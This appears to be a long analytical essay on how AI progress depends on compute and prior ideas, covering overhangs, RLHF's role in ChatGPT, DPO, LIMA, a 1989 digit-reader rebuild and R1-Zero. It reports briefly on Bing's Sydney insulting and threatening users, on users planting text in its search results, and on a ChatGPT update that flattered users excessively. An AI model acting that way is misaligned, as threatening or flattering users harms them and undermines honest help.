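*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat the transformer experiments in about 7 hours, but would take two years to repeat Hoffmann's. Only 7 of the 36 innovations came from academic groups.

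Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a large cluster for a short time. Researchers used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s to test one method for splitting up training.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of ideas. About half of the innovations used less compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model of 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. But these figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, later tests at full scale, and anything that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

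The compute required for innovations that need a significant number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. That is faster than chips have become cheaper but slower than training compute has grown, so a typical innovation takes a shrinking share of the largest developers' compute, while everyone else finds it harder to contribute.

Small experiments can also miss ideas whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea might even look harmful in a small test. For example, a laboratory that compared Kaplan's scaling rule with Hoffmann's at 10^19 operations would have seen almost no difference. Porian's team found the error at that scale only because they measured how the best model size changed over many runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses Barnett's figures but adds that testing at scale takes much more compute, and that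 nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

If ideas do need compute, slower growth in compute delays both the training run that reaches a milestone and the ideas that would have reduced the compute it needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models both effects. In its illustrative scenario, AI that completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI doesn't set off rapid progress by automating its own research. That assumption looks weaker since METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic.

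Ideas can also make up for missing compute. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, while a Llama model that was no more capable took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Developing the ideas also took compute, and the experiments behind two of them used more than 10^23 operations each.

### When compute piles up

An overhang is compute that is available but can't yet produce a milestone because an idea is missing. In a prerequisite graph, the idea is then on the critical path and compute has slack. If compute grows g-fold a year and the idea comes x years after there is enough compute, by then there is g^x times as much compute as the milestone needs.

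Suppose there is enough compute for a first milestone in month 40, and a later, more dangerous milestone needs the same idea and 17 times as much compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, there is enough for the second milestone in month 64.

| Idea arrives in month | First milestone | Compute then, as a multiple of what it needs | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 1× | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.2× | 64 |
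| 64 | 64 | 17× | 64 |
| 70 | 70 | 34× | 70 |

The argument for closing an overhang early is that it gives people time to prepare without making the dangerous system arrive sooner. If the idea comes in month 40 instead of month 64, people have two years to study the weaker system. If it comes in month 64 or later, both systems arrive together and there is no warning.

Critics answer that this works only if somebody else would have found the idea before there was enough compute to reach the dangerous milestone. If everyone else would have found it only in month 70, finding it in month 40 brings the milestone forward by six months. If the idea is the only thing missing, finding it sooner is harmful to anyone who fears the result.

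The early idea must also have no other effect on later progress. It might attract investment, or give researchers more time with better systems and so lead them to further ideas. The effect of investment is easy to estimate. Suppose reaching the first milestone persuades companies to raise growth in compute from g-fold to h-fold a year. Reaching it x months earlier then brings the later milestone forward by

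x × (1 − ln g / ln h) months

If growth rises from 4.1-fold to 5-fold, a 10-month head start on the first milestone brings the dangerous one forward by 1.2 months. If growth rises from 2-fold to 5-fold, the dangerous milestone comes 5.7 months sooner. Closing an overhang therefore usually does some harm, but it can bring the dangerous milestone forward by much less time than it adds between the two milestones. People who want more time for safety research have to judge whether a year with a capable system is worth more to them than a month or two without one.

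Under steady exponential growth, a gain equal to three months of progress brings every later milestone forward by three months, whether the gain comes early or late. The time saved therefore doesn't grow, contrary to some critics' further claim that a small early gain compounds into a large one.

A deliberate pause in AI development can create an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops at one level of capability while compute keeps growing. The pause delays the next milestone by its full length, but the laboratory then reaches later milestones faster than it otherwise would, so the end of the process is delayed by less. In this model, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts early but raises it if it starts after month 12.8.

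That result for early pauses assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month exactly twice as risky. Passing the same milestones then carries the same risk at any speed, because a laboratory moving twice as fast takes half as long. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly risk, perhaps because people have too little time to notice and fix problems, catching up after a pause adds danger. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, worries about this case because compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

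## Did reinforcement learning from human feedback hold up chat assistants?

GPT-3 was a base model, so it might respond to a question with an answer or with several more questions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two and a half years later, usually answered. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many people concluded that the lack of RLHF had held up chat assistants. But one of the researchers who developed RLHF thinks a simpler method would have worked almost as well.

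### How RLHF works

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the models in three steps with about 40 contractors.

The contractors began by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised tuning, involved no reinforcement learning.

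They then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

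In the last step the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to increase

r − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability after supervised tuning)

The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from the supervised model, and β sets the penalty's strength. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

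People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written, which gives RLHF an advantage over imitating human-written answers. A trained reward model can also score far more answers than people could.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games |
| September 2019 | RLHF for language models |
| September 2020 | Summaries that people prefer to human-written ones |
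| Early 2022 | InstructGPT |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT |

RLHF in its modern form appeared in the same month as the transformer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or game-playing agents and asked which clip showed better behaviour. A reward model was trained on these choices while the robot or agent learned to maximise the reward the model predicted. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it's unclear how to write a reward formula for one.

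The basic approach predates 2017. Christiano and his co-authors list work on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and say their 2017 method follows two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The earlier method handled simulated worlds with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 method handled robots with dozens. Deep networks accounted for the difference, so even the 2017 method depended on an earlier advance.

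The early results on language were mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones and to those of models with only supervised tuning, but they liked copies of the article's first three sentences even more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that people preferred its model's summaries of Reddit posts to both human-written summaries and those of much larger models with only supervised tuning.

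OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same procedure as InstructGPT, but used new conversational data. Contractors wrote the conversations by playing both the user and the assistant.

### What the assistant needed

A usable chat assistant needs a strong base model, a tuning method that makes the model answer helpfully, and a product that lets the public chat with it.

| Prerequisite | Earlier version | Version in ChatGPT |
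|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-3.5, early 2022 |
| Tuning method | RLHF for summaries, September 2020 | RLHF for instructions, early 2022 |
| Product | Instruction-following models for developers | Free chat website, November 2022 |

GPT-3.5 and the method for tuning it into an assistant were ready at about the same time. When two prerequisites are ready together, finishing only one of them earlier does not make the result possible any sooner. If OpenAI had finished InstructGPT's method in early 2021, it still could not have built an assistant on GPT-3.5 until that model was ready.

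OpenAI then took most of 2022 to release ChatGPT. John Schulman, who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that friends and family tried the chatbot for a while before the public did. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and people at OpenAI were so excited about it that they forgot about chat for a time. Some of those months were therefore slack in the schedule.

The chat format was also an idea in its own right. Schulman recalls that contractors found it hard to judge what a "helpful" continuation of a text would be, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so conversations gave more consistent training data. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman remembers them as mostly for fun, such as playing a character, and unable to help anyone fix their code.

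RLHF may, however, have held up an assistant built on GPT-3, if people would have found one useful in 2021. RLHF for summaries arrived four months after GPT-3, and extending it to all kinds of instructions took about another year and a half. A shortage of compute can't explain that delay, because the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The time went on hiring and training contractors, collecting prompts and getting the method to work.

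But OpenAI could already make GPT-3 follow instructions without reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned only with supervised learning.

### RLHF was waiting for better language models

Paul Christiano wanted to use RLHF on language models from the start. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who later led the work on the first GPT, built a prototype with LSTM language models. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language in the first half of 2018, and has since said that his timetable was about 2.5 times too optimistic. A team completed the first RLHF project on language models in 2019, working in parallel with the development of GPT-2.

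The failed prototype suggests that RLHF was ready before there was a language model worth using it on. But it was only one short attempt, and the team also had to build the software for training large language models, so weak models may not have been the only obstacle.

OpenAI's safety researchers responded by helping to build bigger models. Dario Amodei, who had overseen the 2017 work at OpenAI, says in a conversation between Anthropic's founders, published by the company, that the "whole reason" for scaling up the models was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, plans for RLHF brought the base model forward, and the base model in turn brought RLHF forward. This doesn't create a loop in the graph, because the plan came first, then the larger models, then RLHF that worked on them. But "whole reason" is probably too strong. Another founder adds that the team also wanted to forecast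 AI trends, and Christiano says that Radford's work on the first GPT had nothing to do with safety.

A model of the size available in 2019 was already large enough to benefit from human feedback. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 had, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates what was possible in 2019, because the small InstructGPT started from a base model trained on more text than GPT-2 and learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. People may also prefer a small model's polite answer to GPT-3's rambling and still find the small model useless for programming. Schulman says GPT-3.5's skill with code was one of the things that excited the team.

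### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published an essay defending his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI's profitability at the time, because imitation learning (another name for supervised tuning) works nearly as well and developers have plenty of cruder tricks for fixing obvious problems. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

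Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Other companies did not seem about to develop it. Habryka wrote that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

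Christiano disagreed about what had changed. He argued that GPT-3.5 was considerably more capable than GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for ordinary people, whereas the earlier models were for developers and much harder to access. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT greatly surprised them. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised tuning on good dialogues.

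Habryka thought this was probably the main point of disagreement. He argued that writing enough good examples would have been much more painful and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the chatbot away from controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that examples give finer control than rankings but worse results, and that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their much weaker base models.

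Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have done RLHF. Christiano said that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. He wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle.

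The evidence is mixed on whether RLHF held up chat assistants. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT appeared, but one of Sparrow's developers was Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. Ouyang and colleagues also list research groups that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story writing between 2016 and 2020. The idea was widespread, but nearly all the people who could make it work on a large language model had ties to one team. That team's head start could explain why no independent group had tried to catch up.

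### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

Both men then estimated how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka started from $10 billion of extra investment, out of a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that this could be right for such a broad definition of AI investment. The extra $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a lasting increase of that size in compute means reaching any given level roughly 4 to 11 days sooner, which is close to the one or two weeks Christiano estimated for the effect of the money alone.

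Habryka got a higher figure partly because he thought this money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and so count for 3 to 5 times as much. With that multiplier, the same check gives 2 to 7 weeks. The rest of his estimate comes from the chance that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

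These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF gets only part of the credit. Habryka gave it at least half, which would make it worth at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought nearly all of the effect would have happened anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment had moved forward in time, and how far.

A prerequisite graph leaves this effect out because it treats the date of each new generation of chips and models as fixed unless the date of a prerequisite changes. ChatGPT wasn't a prerequisite for any later base model, but it may have led companies to pay for one sooner. It couldn't have brought GPT-4 forward this way, because GPT-4 had finished training three months before ChatGPT's release. For models that companies began after 2022, RLHF may well have affected the date mainly through investment. Nobody has measured this effect,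 and the people who made the two estimates knew they were making informed guesses.

### Testing the claim that imitation works nearly as well

The technical part of the dispute is easier to test. Ouyang and colleagues had people compare the outputs of the largest InstructGPT with those of other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| InstructGPT compared with | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
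|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a public collection of language tasks | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, another such collection | 78% |
| GPT-3 with supervised tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |

RLHF clearly improved on supervised tuning, but supervised tuning had already produced a good part of the gain from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. If preferences behaved like chess results, where the difference in rating determines how often each player wins, supervised tuning would account for about 40% of that gain and RLHF for the other 60%. This split is rough because the figures in the table don't fit a single rating scale perfectly.

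The public collections did badly because they contain mostly tasks that can be graded automatically, such as classification and short factual questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. So the content of the examples mattered as well as the training method, and anyone building an assistant from public datasets alone would have been disappointed.

The experiment wasn't quite a fair test of the dispute, because nobody put as much effort into collecting more or better examples for supervised tuning as went into RLHF. The RLHF model had all the contractors' written answers plus 33,000 sets of rankings, and its reinforcement learning used 12 times as much compute as the supervised tuning. A fairer comparison would use the method Schulman described to Patel, in which people edit the model's own answers, the model trains on the edited versions, and the process repeats several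 times. Schulman thought that doing this with GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though it would have taken real work. A single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating text it wouldn't have produced itself.

Schulman's opinion is more credible because he led the project that chose RLHF and so had an interest in defending that choice. "Imitation" also covers several methods. The simplest uses only what people write, while Schulman's version uses human corrections of the model's output, a method he said looks "a bit more like RL".

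In 2022, OpenAI sold developers a similar in-between product, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning on human-written examples and on those of its own answers that reviewers had rated highest. Text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, had full RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. Another participant in the discussion had run a few small Turing tests on 002 and found it unimpressive, then noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better at dialogue. Both observations are weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because the models may also have differed in their other training data, and ChatGPT had additional training on conversations.

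### The trouble with Bing's chatbot

People can prefer a chatbot's answers on average even if a rare few are terrible, and those few most worry a company that releases a chatbot to millions of people. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to its search engine Bing. It soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users.

In the discussion thread *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4. The evidence that it was tuned without RLHF is less direct. Microsoft's public account of the training mentions fine-tuning and automatic testing but not reinforcement learning, and Sydney often got stuck repeating itself, as base models do.

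Habryka took this as a natural experiment. He argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and got a product that was not economically viable. If he is right, RLHF was close to a strict prerequisite for a chatbot that a large company could safely offer.

There are several other possible reasons for Sydney's behaviour. It read live search results, including articles about its own outbursts, and some users planted text for it to find. Microsoft was in a great hurry, and according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the thread, OpenAI had warned it that the model needed more training. One participant pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA had no RLHF and didn't repeat themselves like this, so Microsoft's examples may have been poor. Mikhail Parakhin, the manager in charge, wrote that earlier versions had run for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with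 no complaints of this kind, though the first of those versions used a different model.

Another result from Ouyang and colleagues weakens the argument. When they tested how often models write offensive text, the version with only supervised tuning was the least offensive. They suspected that it gave very short or broken answers, so this isn't a clear win for imitation. Sydney is good evidence that careless supervised tuning is risky with a powerful model, but weak evidence about what OpenAI could have achieved with a year of careful supervised tuning.

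### Later substitutes

Since ChatGPT, researchers have found other ways to do the work of RLHF, and they help to show which parts of it were necessary.

In May 2023, researchers at Meta published LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human rankings. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. This is the best single piece of evidence for Christiano's view. However, LIMA's base model was trained on several times as much text as GPT-3, and its developers acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants.

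*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to train a model using written feedback. A person explains what is wrong with an answer, the model writes several improved versions, and a scoring function picks the one that best follows the feedback. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the chosen versions. This was possible by April 2022, before ChatGPT, but it works only with a strong base model. In a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 followed the feedback 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters, 8.7% with about 6.7 billion, and about 1% at smaller sizes.

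**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** Rafailov and colleagues showed in May 2023 that developers can leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. When a language model has fully optimised the RLHF objective, the reward for each answer equals

r = β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability before) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the formula for preferences given earlier. The constant cancels because both answers are to the same prompt. The resulting formula contains only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons, much as in supervised tuning.

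In December 2022 Anthropic described a method that replaces some human feedback with AI feedback. A language model compares answers according to a list of written principles, and the rest of the procedure is like RLHF. The method needs a model that is already good enough to judge, so the base model is again the limiting factor. Christiano says he and his colleagues discussed at the time whether later models might predict human judgements well enough to make collecting them unnecessary.

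DPO replaces the reinforcement learning in RLHF but still needs the comparisons, while AI feedback replaces many of the human comparisons and keeps the reinforcement learning. Neither the reinforcement learning nor the human comparisons looks indispensable on its own. But both methods drew on RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, and Anthropic's researchers included several who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Without RLHF, both methods might also have come later. LIMA and written feedback depend less on RLHF, since they need only a base model, some people and ordinary training.

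### What assistants use now

Developers still use RLHF, alongside other training methods. For Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta combined supervised tuning with DPO, and used a reward model only to select good answers for the supervised tuning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then added a stage that used reward models to approximate human preferences on all other tasks.

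OpenAI gave an unusually open account of its training methods in May 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company starts with supervised tuning on answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from many sources. The faulty update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another source. In January 2026, Anthropic explained that its Claude models use a written constitution to produce much of their own training data, including rankings of possible answers. The companies with the strongest models publish few other details, so it is uncertain how much of a 2026 assistant's training relies on human judgements.

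Tuning as a whole matters a great deal. Patel told Schulman that GPT-4's Elo rating had risen by about 100 points since its release, which means that people prefer the newer version 64% of the time. Schulman agreed that most of the rise came from better training after the base model was finished. He credited many separate improvements in the data and the process, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone.

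### Without RLHF, or with it sooner

The evidence best fits the view that RLHF was the best of several ways to build a chat assistant, and that it made the assistant better and perhaps somewhat earlier. GPT-3.5 was ready in early 2022, OpenAI already had supervised models that followed instructions, and the chat format would also have helped contractors write good examples. Without RLHF, OpenAI could have spent 2022 training models on successive rounds of edited answers. That would probably have produced a usable assistant within months of ChatGPT's actual release date, but with more embarrassing failures. The length of the delay would have depended on how many such failures OpenAI was willing to tolerate. Microsoft tolerated many, but only after ChatGPT had given it a rival to catch up with.

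Earlier RLHF would have helped ChatGPT even less, because ChatGPT had to wait for GPT-3.5. An assistant built on GPT-3 could have arrived up to four months earlier if the 2020 summarisation method alone had come sooner, and more than a year earlier if the work on general instructions had too. Christiano concedes that most of the research meant to follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other to help human judges, didn't work well on models up to GPT-3, so people could have waited and worked on other things in the meantime.

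The answer depends on when a strong base model could have existed. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a secondhand summary of a later interview, quotes Schulman as saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. RLHF for language models barely worked then, so if a strong base model had existed that early, the tuning method, whether RLHF or careful imitation, could have held up chat assistants.

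## Can experiments show which ideas need which others?

Schulman's claim that a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level by 2018 or 2019 would cost too much to check, but researchers can test smaller claims of the same kind. They can add later ideas to an old system, or remove a supposed prerequisite from a new one, and see how well the changed system works. They can also test whether a solver can find an idea it has never come across.

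### A digit reader from 1989 with the ideas of 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it, then added later ideas one after another without changing the network's size. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the exercise into notebooks that students can run.

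The network has 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection called MNIST. The 1989 network misread 102 of its 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Test digits misread (of 2,007) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
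| A loss function designed for choosing between categories | 87 |
| The AdamW training method | 72 |
| Shifting training images by up to a pixel, and training for longer | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), ReLU units, and training for longer still | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors, but they made training almost four times as long. On the 1989 workstation, it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of 3. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so a digit reader with 1.6% errors was possible on the computers of 1989. But some of the ideas it used came later. Dropout dates from 2012 and the first version of Adam from 2014.

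Faster computers may have been a prerequisite for discovering some of these methods, even though they weren't one for using them. Karpathy's laptop repeated the original training run in 90 seconds. Fifty experiments of that length take 75 minutes, but they would have taken 150 days on the workstation.

The field didn't need these particular methods either. By 1998 LeCun and colleagues had an error rate below 1% on MNIST without dropout or Adam, by using a larger network and many more images. The two test sets differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but more data and compute could clearly produce much of the same improvement.

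Karpathy also tested the effect of more data. Training the 1989 design on 50,000 images instead of 7,291 cut the errors from 82 to 54, and adding the modern methods cut them to 24. On their own, the modern methods divided the errors by 2.6 and the extra data divided them by 1.5. If the two effects were independent, together they would divide the errors by 3.9, but the measured reduction was 3.4-fold. Some overlap makes sense, because dropout, shifted images and extra data all keep a network from memorising its training examples.

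After that, Karpathy ran out of ideas that helped. A tiny image transformer with about as many parameters as the 1989 network did worse than the old design. Transformers rely on residual connections and normalisation, which mostly help keep training stable in much larger networks, so in 1989 these techniques would have made little difference until bigger machines arrived. Karpathy concluded that he would eventually have been stuck in 1989 without a bigger computer.

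One small task can't support much more than that. The drop from 32 errors to 24 could be partly luck. Karpathy also reported errors on the same test images after every change, and choosing changes by their results on those images tends to exaggerate their benefit.

### Reasoning without human examples

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason without using human preferences or, after pretraining, worked examples of reasoning. Many people had thought both were necessary. DeepSeek gave its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems in mathematics and programming, and a program rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

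On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, accuracy was 86.7%. An early version of OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time, scored 74.4% on single attempts.

So neither preferences nor worked examples are a strict prerequisite for a strong reasoner. Here too, the answer depends on which milestone is meant. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples when it trained R1, the model it meant people to use.

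The removal was also less complete than it looks, because DeepSeek left worked reasoning out of only the last stage of training, and the base model, V3-Base, had already read plenty of it. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages used for pretraining included many answers written by OpenAI's models. In a critical study of R1-Zero's method from March 2025, Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base sometimes stopped to reconsider its own answers before any reinforcement learning.

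The training method itself explains why the base model matters so much. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If all the answers in a group are wrong, none is better than the others on correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. When the base model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of k answers contains at least one correct one is

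1 − (1 − p)^k

With 16 answers in a group, the chances are:

| How often the base model solves the problem | Groups with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 81% |
| 1 time in 100 | 15% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 0.016% |

A base model that is only somewhat weaker may therefore get almost no signal to learn from on hard problems, unless easier problems teach it something that carries over.

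DeepSeek saw something like this. It first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to larger models.

### What the base model has to bring

Model size is only part of the explanation. Gandhi and colleagues (March 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two 3-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama stalled at about 30%.

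The researchers read the models' answers and found that Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends before reinforcement learning began, while Llama rarely did. So they tuned Llama on examples of these habits written by a stronger model, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

Two controls make this more convincing than most experiments of its kind. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well, so Llama wasn't just learning solutions. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler didn't help, so extra length alone wasn't enough. The researchers also got the effect without tuning on Countdown by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected and rewritten to bring out the same habits.

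Reasoning habits were a prerequisite for this training to work on Countdown. A base model could get them in at least two ways, from the right pretraining text or from a short round of imitation, either of which was enough. Worked examples of reasoning are therefore an alternative prerequisite, and R1-Zero didn't need them because its base model already had the habits.

Shao and colleagues (June 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Similar training did little for Llama or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something already in Qwen.

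That something may have been memory of the problems themselves. Wu and colleagues found in July 2025 that when the same Qwen model was given the first 60% of a problem from that set, it could complete the rest word for word 55% of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised, only training with correct rewards gave steady gains. Testing a method on one family of models can therefore lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about it. Memorisation is less of a concern with Countdown because a program generates its puzzles.

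### Does the training add abilities or only bring them out?

Yue and colleagues (April 2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model any ability that its base model lacked. They allowed many attempts at each problem, sometimes hundreds or more, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, and for a single problem it follows the same formula as the groups of answers above.

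The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved all 19 problems that the trained model solved, plus 4 more. Neither solved the remaining 7.

A hypothetical case shows how the lines can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem in one half of a test on 10% of attempts, and each problem in the other half on 2%. The trained model solves those in the first half on 70% of attempts but can no longer solve any in the second.

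| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 35% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The training made the model far more useful but slightly narrowed what it could do. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

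One reply is that an answer can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand tries can get some right with bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read a sample of answers to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning in most cases. Wen and colleagues (June 2025) had another model check the reasoning in every answer. When both had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even with up to 1,024 attempts. This result depends on how good the checking model was.

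Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the original failed on every attempt. But the original had already been trained on R1's answers, so a strong base model contributed to this result as well.

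The argument also depends partly on what counts as having an ability. If a proof needs 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Raising the reliability of each step to 99% brings that to about one in seven. The base model could already do each step, but the finished proof is new for any practical purpose. The practical sense is the relevant one for dating a milestone, because a milestone arrives when someone can produce the result.

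Controlled pretraining experiments give the cleanest evidence. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (December 2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced real gains on problems slightly beyond those in the pretraining data. It could also extend a kind of reasoning to a new setting, but only if the pretraining data included a little from that setting, around 1%. The models and problems were much simpler than real assistants and the tasks they handle.

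These results suggest that the lack of a strong enough base model is most likely what held back the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. The basic idea of rewarding correct answers was already years old. DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024 and R1-Zero less than four weeks later, which suggests that the step from base model to reasoning model was short. However, work on the two must have overlapped, and o1 had already shown that something similar was possible. The reward method would probably have made little difference in 2020, because models then so rarely solved the problems they could have learned from.

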